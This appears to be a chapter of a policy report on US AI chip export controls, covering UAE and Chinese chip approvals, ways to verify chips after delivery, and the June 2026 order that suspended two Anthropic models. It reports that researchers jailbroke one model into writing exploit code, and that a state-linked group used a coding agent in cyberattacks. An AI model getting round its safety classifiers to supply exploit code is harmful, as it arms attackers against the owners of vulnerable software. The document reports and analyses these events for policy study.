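Finally, G42 orders another 50,000 chips in May 2027, when its exemption may have ended. Unless BIS decides otherwise, the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, and the companies must apply again to stay on the list if they have not become US companies by then. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, a law firm's guide to the rule, lists this deadline among the pitfalls for exporters. The rule does not require the companies to return chips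 they already have.

BIS did not specify what becoming a US company would require. Moving G42's headquarters to the United States would make the company easier for BIS to regulate, but would not change who runs the data centres in Abu Dhabi. The move might also let G42 use the November rule's exclusion for American companies in Malaysia and the other four countries.

### What the public can see of the conditions

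The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them, so some details may have been unsettled when the department announced the approvals.

| Condition | What is public | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may hold the chips | In the UAE, the list of approved recipients | Exporters, then BIS | Penalties for shipping or transferring chips without a licence |
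| Physical and network security | That requirements exist | BIS | Not published |
| Reports to the US government | That requirements exist | BIS | Not published |
| Limits on Chinese customers | The general rules on owners, listed companies and rentals | Exporters, data-centre operators and BIS | Penalties, or refusal of future licences |
| G42 and Core42 becoming US companies | The deadline of 6 April 2027 | BIS | Exemption ends unless BIS renews it |
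| Investment in the United States | General commitments | Not published | Not published |

The investment commitments are hard to assess. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, described Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories as part of a long-term strategy. Neither the Commerce Department's statement nor the July rule ties chip deliveries to a specific amount of investment.

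Some terms are kept secret for good reasons: a detailed security plan would help a thief, and the law restricts what BIS can disclose about licences. But secrecy also prevents other buyers from learning what they would have to do to get the same treatment, and outsiders cannot tell whether BIS has overlooked a breach. BIS could publish the number of inspections and their results without revealing how the buildings are protected.

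### How to check on chips after delivery

BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but the agency has few staff and old technology for the amount of equipment it oversees. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think even the $450 million budget the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully solve these problems. They recommend giving much of the work to exporters and independent auditors, though BIS has no system for accrediting auditors.

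An inspector visits the data centre and compares the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the official records. BIS's records show what companies have shipped over time, but not necessarily what is in a data centre now. Data centres approved as validated end users must keep inventories, but BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventories.

Inspectors also have to confirm that the chips are real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels to fool inspectors, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check people's credentials and test that the equipment works. Video inspections are cheaper, but the operator could use AI to fake the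 footage, so an auditor should give staff unexpected instructions during the call.

**Random returns.** BIS could instead pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy. If the owner has diverted a share d of its chips and BIS asks for n of them, the chance that at least one is missing is about:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

For a buyer with 35,000 chips, this gives:

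| Share diverted | Chance of detection with 60 requests | With 300 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (1,750 chips) | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1% (350 chips) | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% (35 chips) | 6% | 26% |

A small sample can reveal large-scale smuggling but will often miss a few dozen smuggled chips. The same is true of random checks during an inspection, as long as inspectors can recognise fakes.

Returning chips need not disrupt a data centre much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a group of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips whose operator replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, the owner of 35,000 chips would already replace about 158 a year. Removing GB300s may be harder, because they usually come in tightly connected racks.

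A chip's response time can also help verify its location. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go there and back, so a chip that replies to a server in Abu Dhabi within 3 milliseconds is at most about 300 kilometres away. A reply from southern China, some 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 60 milliseconds.

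A slow reply does not prove that someone has moved the chip, because the network may be congested or the operator may be delaying the signal. Smugglers might also use unusually fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take control of the server. The method works only on chips that are running and connected, so it cannot locate chips stored in a warehouse.

It would be cheap, however. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' software would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. Nvidia describes its software as opt-in, so a dishonest owner would leave it off unless the terms of sale required its use.

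Even perfect location checks would not show who is using a chip. If G42 rented 10,000 GB300s to a Chinese company, the checks would correctly show that every chip was in Abu Dhabi. To identify the Chinese company, an auditor would have to examine how much computing power G42 provides to each customer and who owns those customers. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as moderately effective but relatively invasive. Nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

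### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make some of these checks mandatory. Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters (2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips.

The department could choose a fairly weak method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as possible ways to comply. A company's statement about its own chips would add little to the promises buyers already make. Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice.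 An owner who knew the date could prepare for the inspection.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this to reporters. Its work on a similar tool makes Foster's account plausible, though determined smugglers may be able to defeat a tool that works for willing customers.

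In November, supporters tried to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. The committee's text would apply to chips that companies export or transfer, so G42 and Humain might face no new duties for chips installed before the requirement takes effect.

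### Is this what successful steering looks like?

The Gulf agreements are arguably the best example of steering so far. G42 reportedly gave up Chinese equipment and got American chips. American cloud companies can now bring their own chips into the UAE without a licence, and Humain is buying from Nvidia and AMD. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and argues that the November approvals set a useful precedent for other agreements.

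BIS can also watch these two big companies more closely than it could hundreds of small buyers, and both have reputations and future orders to protect.

It is less clear how much of the computing power will serve people in the Gulf. Humain has set aside 50 of its 84 new megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That may suit the United States, but it means Saudi Arabia is partly providing land and electricity for an American company. Counting every chip in the country as Saudi adoption of American AI would exaggerate the programme's success.

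Critics worry more about China. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports the objection that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing. A company can remove Huawei's equipment and still serve Chinese customers. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants AI services to become an Emirati export, and careful customer checks will matter more as G42 gains foreign customers.

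Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argues that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security. The November rule is a stronger safeguard than his assurance because it limits large-scale chip rentals by Chinese companies, regardless of G42's private terms. G42 could still rent them up to about 200 GB300s without a licence, less than 1 percent of the 35,000 it could buy under the first approval.

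Another objection is that the United States is letting companies build some of the world's most powerful clusters where it has no police or courts. On the assumptions used earlier for the AI Diffusion Rule, 133,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold for controlling model weights, in about 22 days. The equivalent GB300s would probably take somewhat longer, because much of their advantage is in low-precision arithmetic. The host government could seize or steal the chips, and the owners could also lose them in a war, since Abu Dhabi is just across the Gulf from Iran.

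Supporters can reply that the United States will keep far more computing power at home, and that BIS approved the exports on the understanding that they would not hold back American data centres. American companies running their own sites in the UAE can also control access to their models. This lowers the risk of theft by staff or customers, but it would not stop a government from seizing a site by force.

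The United States also has less leverage once the chips are in place. The November 2025 approvals dealt with this problem fairly well. Each company got a first batch and needed permission for the rest, so it had a lot to lose by breaking its promises.

The July rule removed much of that leverage for nine months. Until April 2027, G42 can buy as many chips as it can afford and Nvidia can deliver, without asking BIS each time. Chip shortages may keep the number down, and G42 will need replacements within a few years. BIS can also remove G42 from the list early. But doing so would punish a company that Microsoft has invested in, from a country that has just helped the United States in a war, so G42 may reasonably doubt that BIS would do it over a minor breach.

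Companies may be stricter than the government for a while. Jensen Huang, who personally promoted Nvidia's chips to Gulf leaders, lost his position as chief executive in November 2026. Winter-Levy told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its existing contracts but focus more on compliance and how customers use the chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the deals would survive because they rest on agreements between governments.

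If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, BIS can let their exemption lapse, approve them again after a proper review, or simply extend the deadline, and outsiders will be able to see which it chooses. An unexplained extension would suggest to other buyers that they can renegotiate conditions after the chips arrive.

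## Selling China second-best chips

In 2025 and 2026 the United States also allowed sales of AI chips to China itself, beginning with a weak one, the H20. Nvidia had designed it to stay within US export limits, and its TPP of about 2,370 is only 15 percent of an H100's. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). Few sales followed. H20 sales were about $50 million for the quarter covered by Nvidia's earnings call that November, according to VectorShift's summary of the call, which attributes the missing orders to geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

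After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. It does as much as the H100 and has faster memory. It is second-best because Nvidia's GB300 has about 3.8 times its total processing performance (TPP).

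### The dependence argument

Supporters of these sales want to steer Chinese developers towards American suppliers instead of denying them chips. The main advocate was Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Caputo and Curi report in *Scoop* (2026) that Huang largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China weaker chips is good for national security.

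The argument has five premises:

1. Chinese developers prefer American chips when they can get them.
2. Developers who use these chips become dependent on them. They write their programs with Nvidia's software tools, so switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting code.
3. American sales leave Chinese chipmakers with a smaller market, so they have less money and fewer users to help them improve.
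4. American companies spend the extra revenue on research, which keeps their next chips ahead.
5. These gains outweigh the computing power China gets, because the United States limits the number of chips and keeps the best ones back.

The argument also assumes that the Chinese government will let its companies buy.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. Suppose China buys S American chips, and a share d of them replace Chinese chips of equal performance that the buyers would otherwise have used. China's gain in computing power is:

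S(1 − d)

With hypothetical values of 200,000 chips and d = 25 percent, China gains the equivalent of 150,000 chips. When chips are scarce, d is probably close to zero, because Chinese manufacturers can sell everything they make anyway. Prices suggest chips are scarce. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the unofficial market in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That was about three times the price a year earlier.

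The premise is more plausible over several years. A Chinese company deciding whether to build another chip factory might hold back if it expected to compete with Nvidia. But the United States would give up computing power now for an uncertain benefit later, which is a bad trade if the next few years of AI development matter most.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

The rule in the Federal Register took effect on 15 January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the United States. The H200 is well below both numerical limits, while AMD's MI325X is just below them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

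Suppose Nvidia wants to send 75,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company. It must first show that the combined TPP of these chips and any H200s it has already exported to China or Macau is no more than 50 percent of the TPP of all the H200s it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H200s to American customers (an invented number), it could send up to 600,000 to China and Macau in total.

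This cap is looser than it appears because it counts years of past sales. It also applies to each product separately, so exports of the MI325X do not use up the H200's allowance. But a chip's allowance stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips.

Nvidia must also certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from making similar or better chips for American users. This condition is demanding if read strictly, because making new H200s could take capacity from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. TSMC makes both with closely related processes, and Nvidia described supply constraints on its November 2025 call. Selling existing stock would not take capacity. The public cannot see what evidence Nvidia gave BIS on this point.

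The customer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons uses and that no military user or company on the Entity List will have remote access. Nvidia must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries. A customer that rents out computing power may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

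Finally, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory chooses the sample and must have no financial stake in the sale.

BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, so the chips have to go through the United States first. This detour also lets the government charge for the sales by collecting a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the country, though the BIS rule itself requires no payment. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports.

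The tariff makes the chips less attractive to buyers or less profitable for Nvidia, depending on who absorbs it. It doesn't make the chips safer, and it gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales.

### What BIS approved

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS's normally confidential decisions. On 19 November 2026, the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications as of 11 May 2026, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

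EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the largest approvals:

| Chinese group | Chips approved | Supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
| Tencent | 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Nvidia |
| DiDi | 75,000 | AMD |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Nvidia |
| BYD | 4,000 | Nvidia |

The Pentagon has identified Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as having ties to the Chinese military. That does not automatically disqualify them, because the January rule has its own definition of a military user. Case-by-case review therefore leaves much to officials' judgement. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. BIS defends the process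 by citing the extra security requirements and the applications it rejected.

### What Beijing let in

Every transaction in the published tables was labelled "Approved, not shipped". Two months later, on 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong.

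The main obstacle by then was the Chinese government. That month The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Beijing might admit fewer than 200,000 in total. It wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference (running trained models).

In August Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing required companies to keep most of the chips they had US licences for outside the mainland. This clashed with the January rule, under which BIS presumes it will deny a licence if a Chinese company wants the chips in a third country such as Malaysia. Hong Kong may have been one of the few places acceptable to both governments, since it is outside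 the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting there for permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

Nvidia's reported sales seem too small to account for that stockpile. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. At CSIS's price of $25,000 per H100, that would buy 96,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

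On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the H200 programme he had lobbied for was under heavy scrutiny. Beijing's import limits would also have been a good commercial reason to stop.

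The US government has not withdrawn its policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed Lutnick to act against companies suspected of diverting chips, but on 20 November he called for no further restrictions on older chips. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said. Congress is considering a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, but the ban would leave the H200 policy in place.

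### The case against selling

Opponents object first to the amount of computing power. Even if every approved chip were an H200, the 879,868 chips would have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, more than six times what the United States approved for G42 in November 2025. On the assumptions used earlier for the AI Diffusion Rule, one batch of 75,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days, while the 10,000 chips that several companies actually received would need about 290 days.

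These figures also make the November rule on rented computing look inconsistent. A data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to rent 758 H100s to Chinese companies, while BIS has approved 75,000 H200s at a time for companies inside China, where American inspectors have much less access. Officials can reply that both cases require a licence and case-by-case review, but if the danger is what Chinese developers can do with the computing power, moving the chips to China does not reduce it.

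The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, sees little long-term benefit in selling H200 chips to China. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that H200s help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power when they train advanced models, but that selling them does not seem to be changing China's drive to make its own chips. It also warns that the licence conditions are hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

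IST points out that Beijing can make companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing American ones. This would reverse the third premise, because each American sale would create demand for Chinese chips. Reserving inference for Chinese chips has a similar effect. Chinese manufacturers get a protected market for work their chips can already do, while developers use Nvidia's chips for training, where Chinese chips lag furthest behind.

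Nvidia also does not need Chinese revenue to pay for research. In the quarter to July 2026, it had revenue of $96.2 billion and operating income of $64 billion, while its operating expenses, which include research, were only $8.2 billion. It forecast no revenue from selling data-centre processors to China the following quarter. The $2.4 billion it then received was about 2 percent of the total revenue it had forecast. Huang once estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, which would be a substantial addition, but with profits this high, a lack of money is unlikely to limit Nvidia's research.

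### Whose predictions have held

Huang's side was right that Chinese companies still want American chips. High prices for H200s are one sign of this demand. Another is that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export limits. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts the list price of the orders at more than $35 billion. Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of them, or roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026).

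But critics were right about the Chinese government, and that has mattered more. Beijing has twice passed up the chance to let its companies buy large numbers of permitted American chips. H20 orders collapsed in 2025, and in 2026 Beijing restricted H200 imports even though its companies were short of computing power. There is no sign so far that American sales have reduced the market for Chinese chips.

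Beijing's caution suggests that the dependence argument is partly right, since a government that saw no danger in relying on American chips would have less reason to keep them out. Supporters can also argue that the offer came too late. The United States had cut off the H20 with little warning, so Chinese officials had good reason to doubt that H200 supplies would last. Steady sales from 2022 might have kept Chinese developers more dependent, but would also have given them far more computing power.

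The critics also predicted a large boost for Chinese laboratories, which has mostly not happened because Beijing kept out chips that Washington had approved. That could change quickly. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Beijing could let them into the mainland without Nvidia shipping another chip.

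## When the control fell on AI models: the June 2026 order

The United States has far more power over an AI model that an American company runs on its own servers than over the chips waiting in Hong Kong, which it cannot call back. The company can cut off a user at any moment. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls this way for the first time, ordering Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew them from everyone, including Americans.

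### From the order to its reversal

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public, and its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, block requests that could help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations that use it to find and fix software weaknesses.

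Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. It required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models.

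The letter was prompted by a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the findings minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order did not keep this particular ability from anyone.

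Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions and their foreign staff use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests.

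Mythos 5 came back more slowly. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for foreign partners. In August, Anthropic began building the model into security products, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers can have Mythos 5 scan their software and suggest repairs but cannot give it instructions directly.

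### What it means to export a model

The AI Diffusion Rule had briefly controlled the weights of advanced models. But people who use a model online never receive its weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign engineers. (US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.)

Rozenshtein, a law professor, explains that the government could instead try to control dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack. That would fit its stated worry better, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if the company's filters were unreliable. Lutnick's order went furthest, covering any use of the models.

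This was a bolder legal claim than the one BIS made in November about rented computing. The November rule regulates shipments of chips, whereas Lutnick treated a foreigner's use of a model on an American server as an export in itself. Mayer Brown points out that BIS still had three advisory opinions to the contrary on its website. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

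### Sorting users

Officials who license chips deal with a few large orders. BIS approved almost 880,000 chips for China through only 21 applications. Anthropic, by contrast, described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If a hypothetical model had 100 million users, 70 million of them foreign, a nationality check that correctly stopped 99.9 percent of the foreigners would still let 70,000 through. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal penalties for breaches.

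A developer may know a user's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves nationality. In these records, a Canadian engineer in Seattle looks much like an American colleague. Many people also use a model through their employer or another company's app, so the developer may not know who they are.

A ban on particular countries would have been easier to apply, though users could evade it by routing their traffic through another country. A list of approved organisations is easier still, and Lutnick used one on 26 June. The list resembles BIS's validated end user scheme, except that the public does not know the criteria for getting on it.

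Sorting users is difficult, but a company that hosts a model can change who uses it, and how, at any time.

| | Chip shipped abroad | Model served online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs checking | A limited number of companies | Potentially hundreds of millions of people |
| What the supplier can see afterwards | Little | Users' requests |
| Effect of cutting off a customer | Stops future deliveries | Stops all use at once |
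| Correcting a mistaken refusal | The buyer waits for delivery | Access can return immediately |
| Adding a safeguard later | Usually needs the owner's cooperation | The supplier changes the service |

Hosted models therefore fit both halves of Farrell and Newman's theory, because the provider can watch users and shut them out. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It can also steer by task instead of by person. For example, it lets a hospital's security team get a repair from Mythos 5 but not ask for an attack.

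In June the government used this precise tool bluntly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new agency with a range of responses. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and closer monitoring, while an acute threat would justify an emergency order. The agency would have 72 hours to review an urgent claim and 30 days to publish a written decision. The hard part would be getting officials to wait even 72 hours if they believed a foreign intelligence service was already using the model.

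### How partners and rivals reacted

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option", as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports. At the G7 summit in Evian, President Emmanuel Macron led talks on giving allies access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

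More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that the order deprived cybersecurity teams of their strongest tools, according to DW. Competitors saw an opportunity. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. Z.ai could not have trained it overnight, so the order gave the company a selling point for a model it had already developed. Japan's Sakana advertised a model without "the risk of export controls".

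Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. The order applied to all foreigners, and Americans lost access to the models too. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that trust between American and European cybersecurity specialists remained strong. But a hospital whose software stops working has the same problem whatever the US government intended.

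*The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares the order with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when the leaks came out and remembers customers looking for alternatives to American technology. The distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. But in 2026 Europe still relied on American technology so much that the Anthropic order alarmed it, so the distrust seems to have changed law and politics more than buying habits.

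### Dependence and its remedies

In August, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey set out in *Sovereign by necessity?* why the order might matter for national security. They begin with what AI lets attackers do. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier.

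Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses first, but only if they have access to the models. Washington can withdraw that access within days. Attackers can open accounts under false pretences or use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A country could therefore lose its best defensive tools while its enemies could still use AI to attack it.

Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries should not respond by trying to train leading models. The cost of hardware and energy for a final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and they consider it out of reach for states starting with little. They recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers and keep an open-weight model on domestic computers as a tested replacement. They estimate that suitable computing capacity would cost each country tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.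 They also recommend that governments negotiate advance notice and exemptions for allies.

This remedy also requires chips. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, its open-weight model announced in July 2026. At CSIS's price of $25,000 per H100, 64 would cost $1.6 million, which almost any government could afford. But a country that replaced American models this way might still need American chips, and a licence to buy them.

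Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue more broadly that the United States cannot keep its lead by denying AI to others. They argue that Chinese developers have reached or approached the frontier despite years of chip controls. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser say sudden cutoffs lead customers to prefer models that nobody can switch off. They would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home.

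A ban on foreign nationals would lock out fewer engineers at American AI companies than they claim. They argue it would exclude most of them, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading companies were born abroad. But many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom Rozenshtein says the export rules do not treat as foreign.

### Are the alternatives good enough?

Both pairs of authors expect cutoffs to push customers towards open-weight models, but they differ on how much those customers would lose by switching. If the open models are nearly as good as the restricted ones, the order mostly hurts American companies. If they are much worse, the order leaves allies exposed, but it also denies enemies something valuable.

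Tests of Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes support a bit of each view:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most severe kind of exploit, out of 41 vulnerabilities | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary Fable 5 customer would get much less help with such tasks. For everyday work, open models are a more realistic substitute. The German Marshall Fund reports that the best Chinese models do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. They are also much cheaper. Gordon (2026) reports in *Fortune* that DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens (roughly words) of output from its V4 Pro, while Fable 5 cost $50.

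DeepSeek put its own lag behind the best models at three to six months. The British measurements give a rough idea of what that lag is worth. If progress on the simulated attack was steady, a sixfold gain over 18 months means:

- after three months: 6^(3/18) ≈ 1.35
- after six months: 6^(6/18) ≈ 1.82

The leading model would therefore complete about 35 to 80 percent more steps than the substitute. That difference could matter a great deal to someone defending a power grid, though the substitute would catch up with today's leading model within half a year. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly reply that a restriction can do harm before it fails.

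Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence is weaker on the effects of denial. The Chinese share on OpenRouter began rising long before June, and developers choosing among dozens of models there probably care more about price than a bank or a ministry does. A narrowing gap also does not prove that chip controls failed, since it might have narrowed faster without them. But their argument about finished models is sound, because no American order can take back weights once a developer has published them.

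Woodward and Rogoyski's case depends on how much advanced models help defenders in practice. They concede that attackers still mostly exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. A poor country would probably gain more security today by fixing those than by buying a backup for Fable 5.

### What 18 days can show about lasting adoption

The June order is most relevant to the fifth premise of steering, about lasting adoption. The order gave buyers a strong reason to want to escape American leverage, but politicians' speeches are poor evidence of what their countries will buy. CEPA, a think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking elsewhere. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* was more cautious, saying that countries "may choose" not to adopt the American AI stack.

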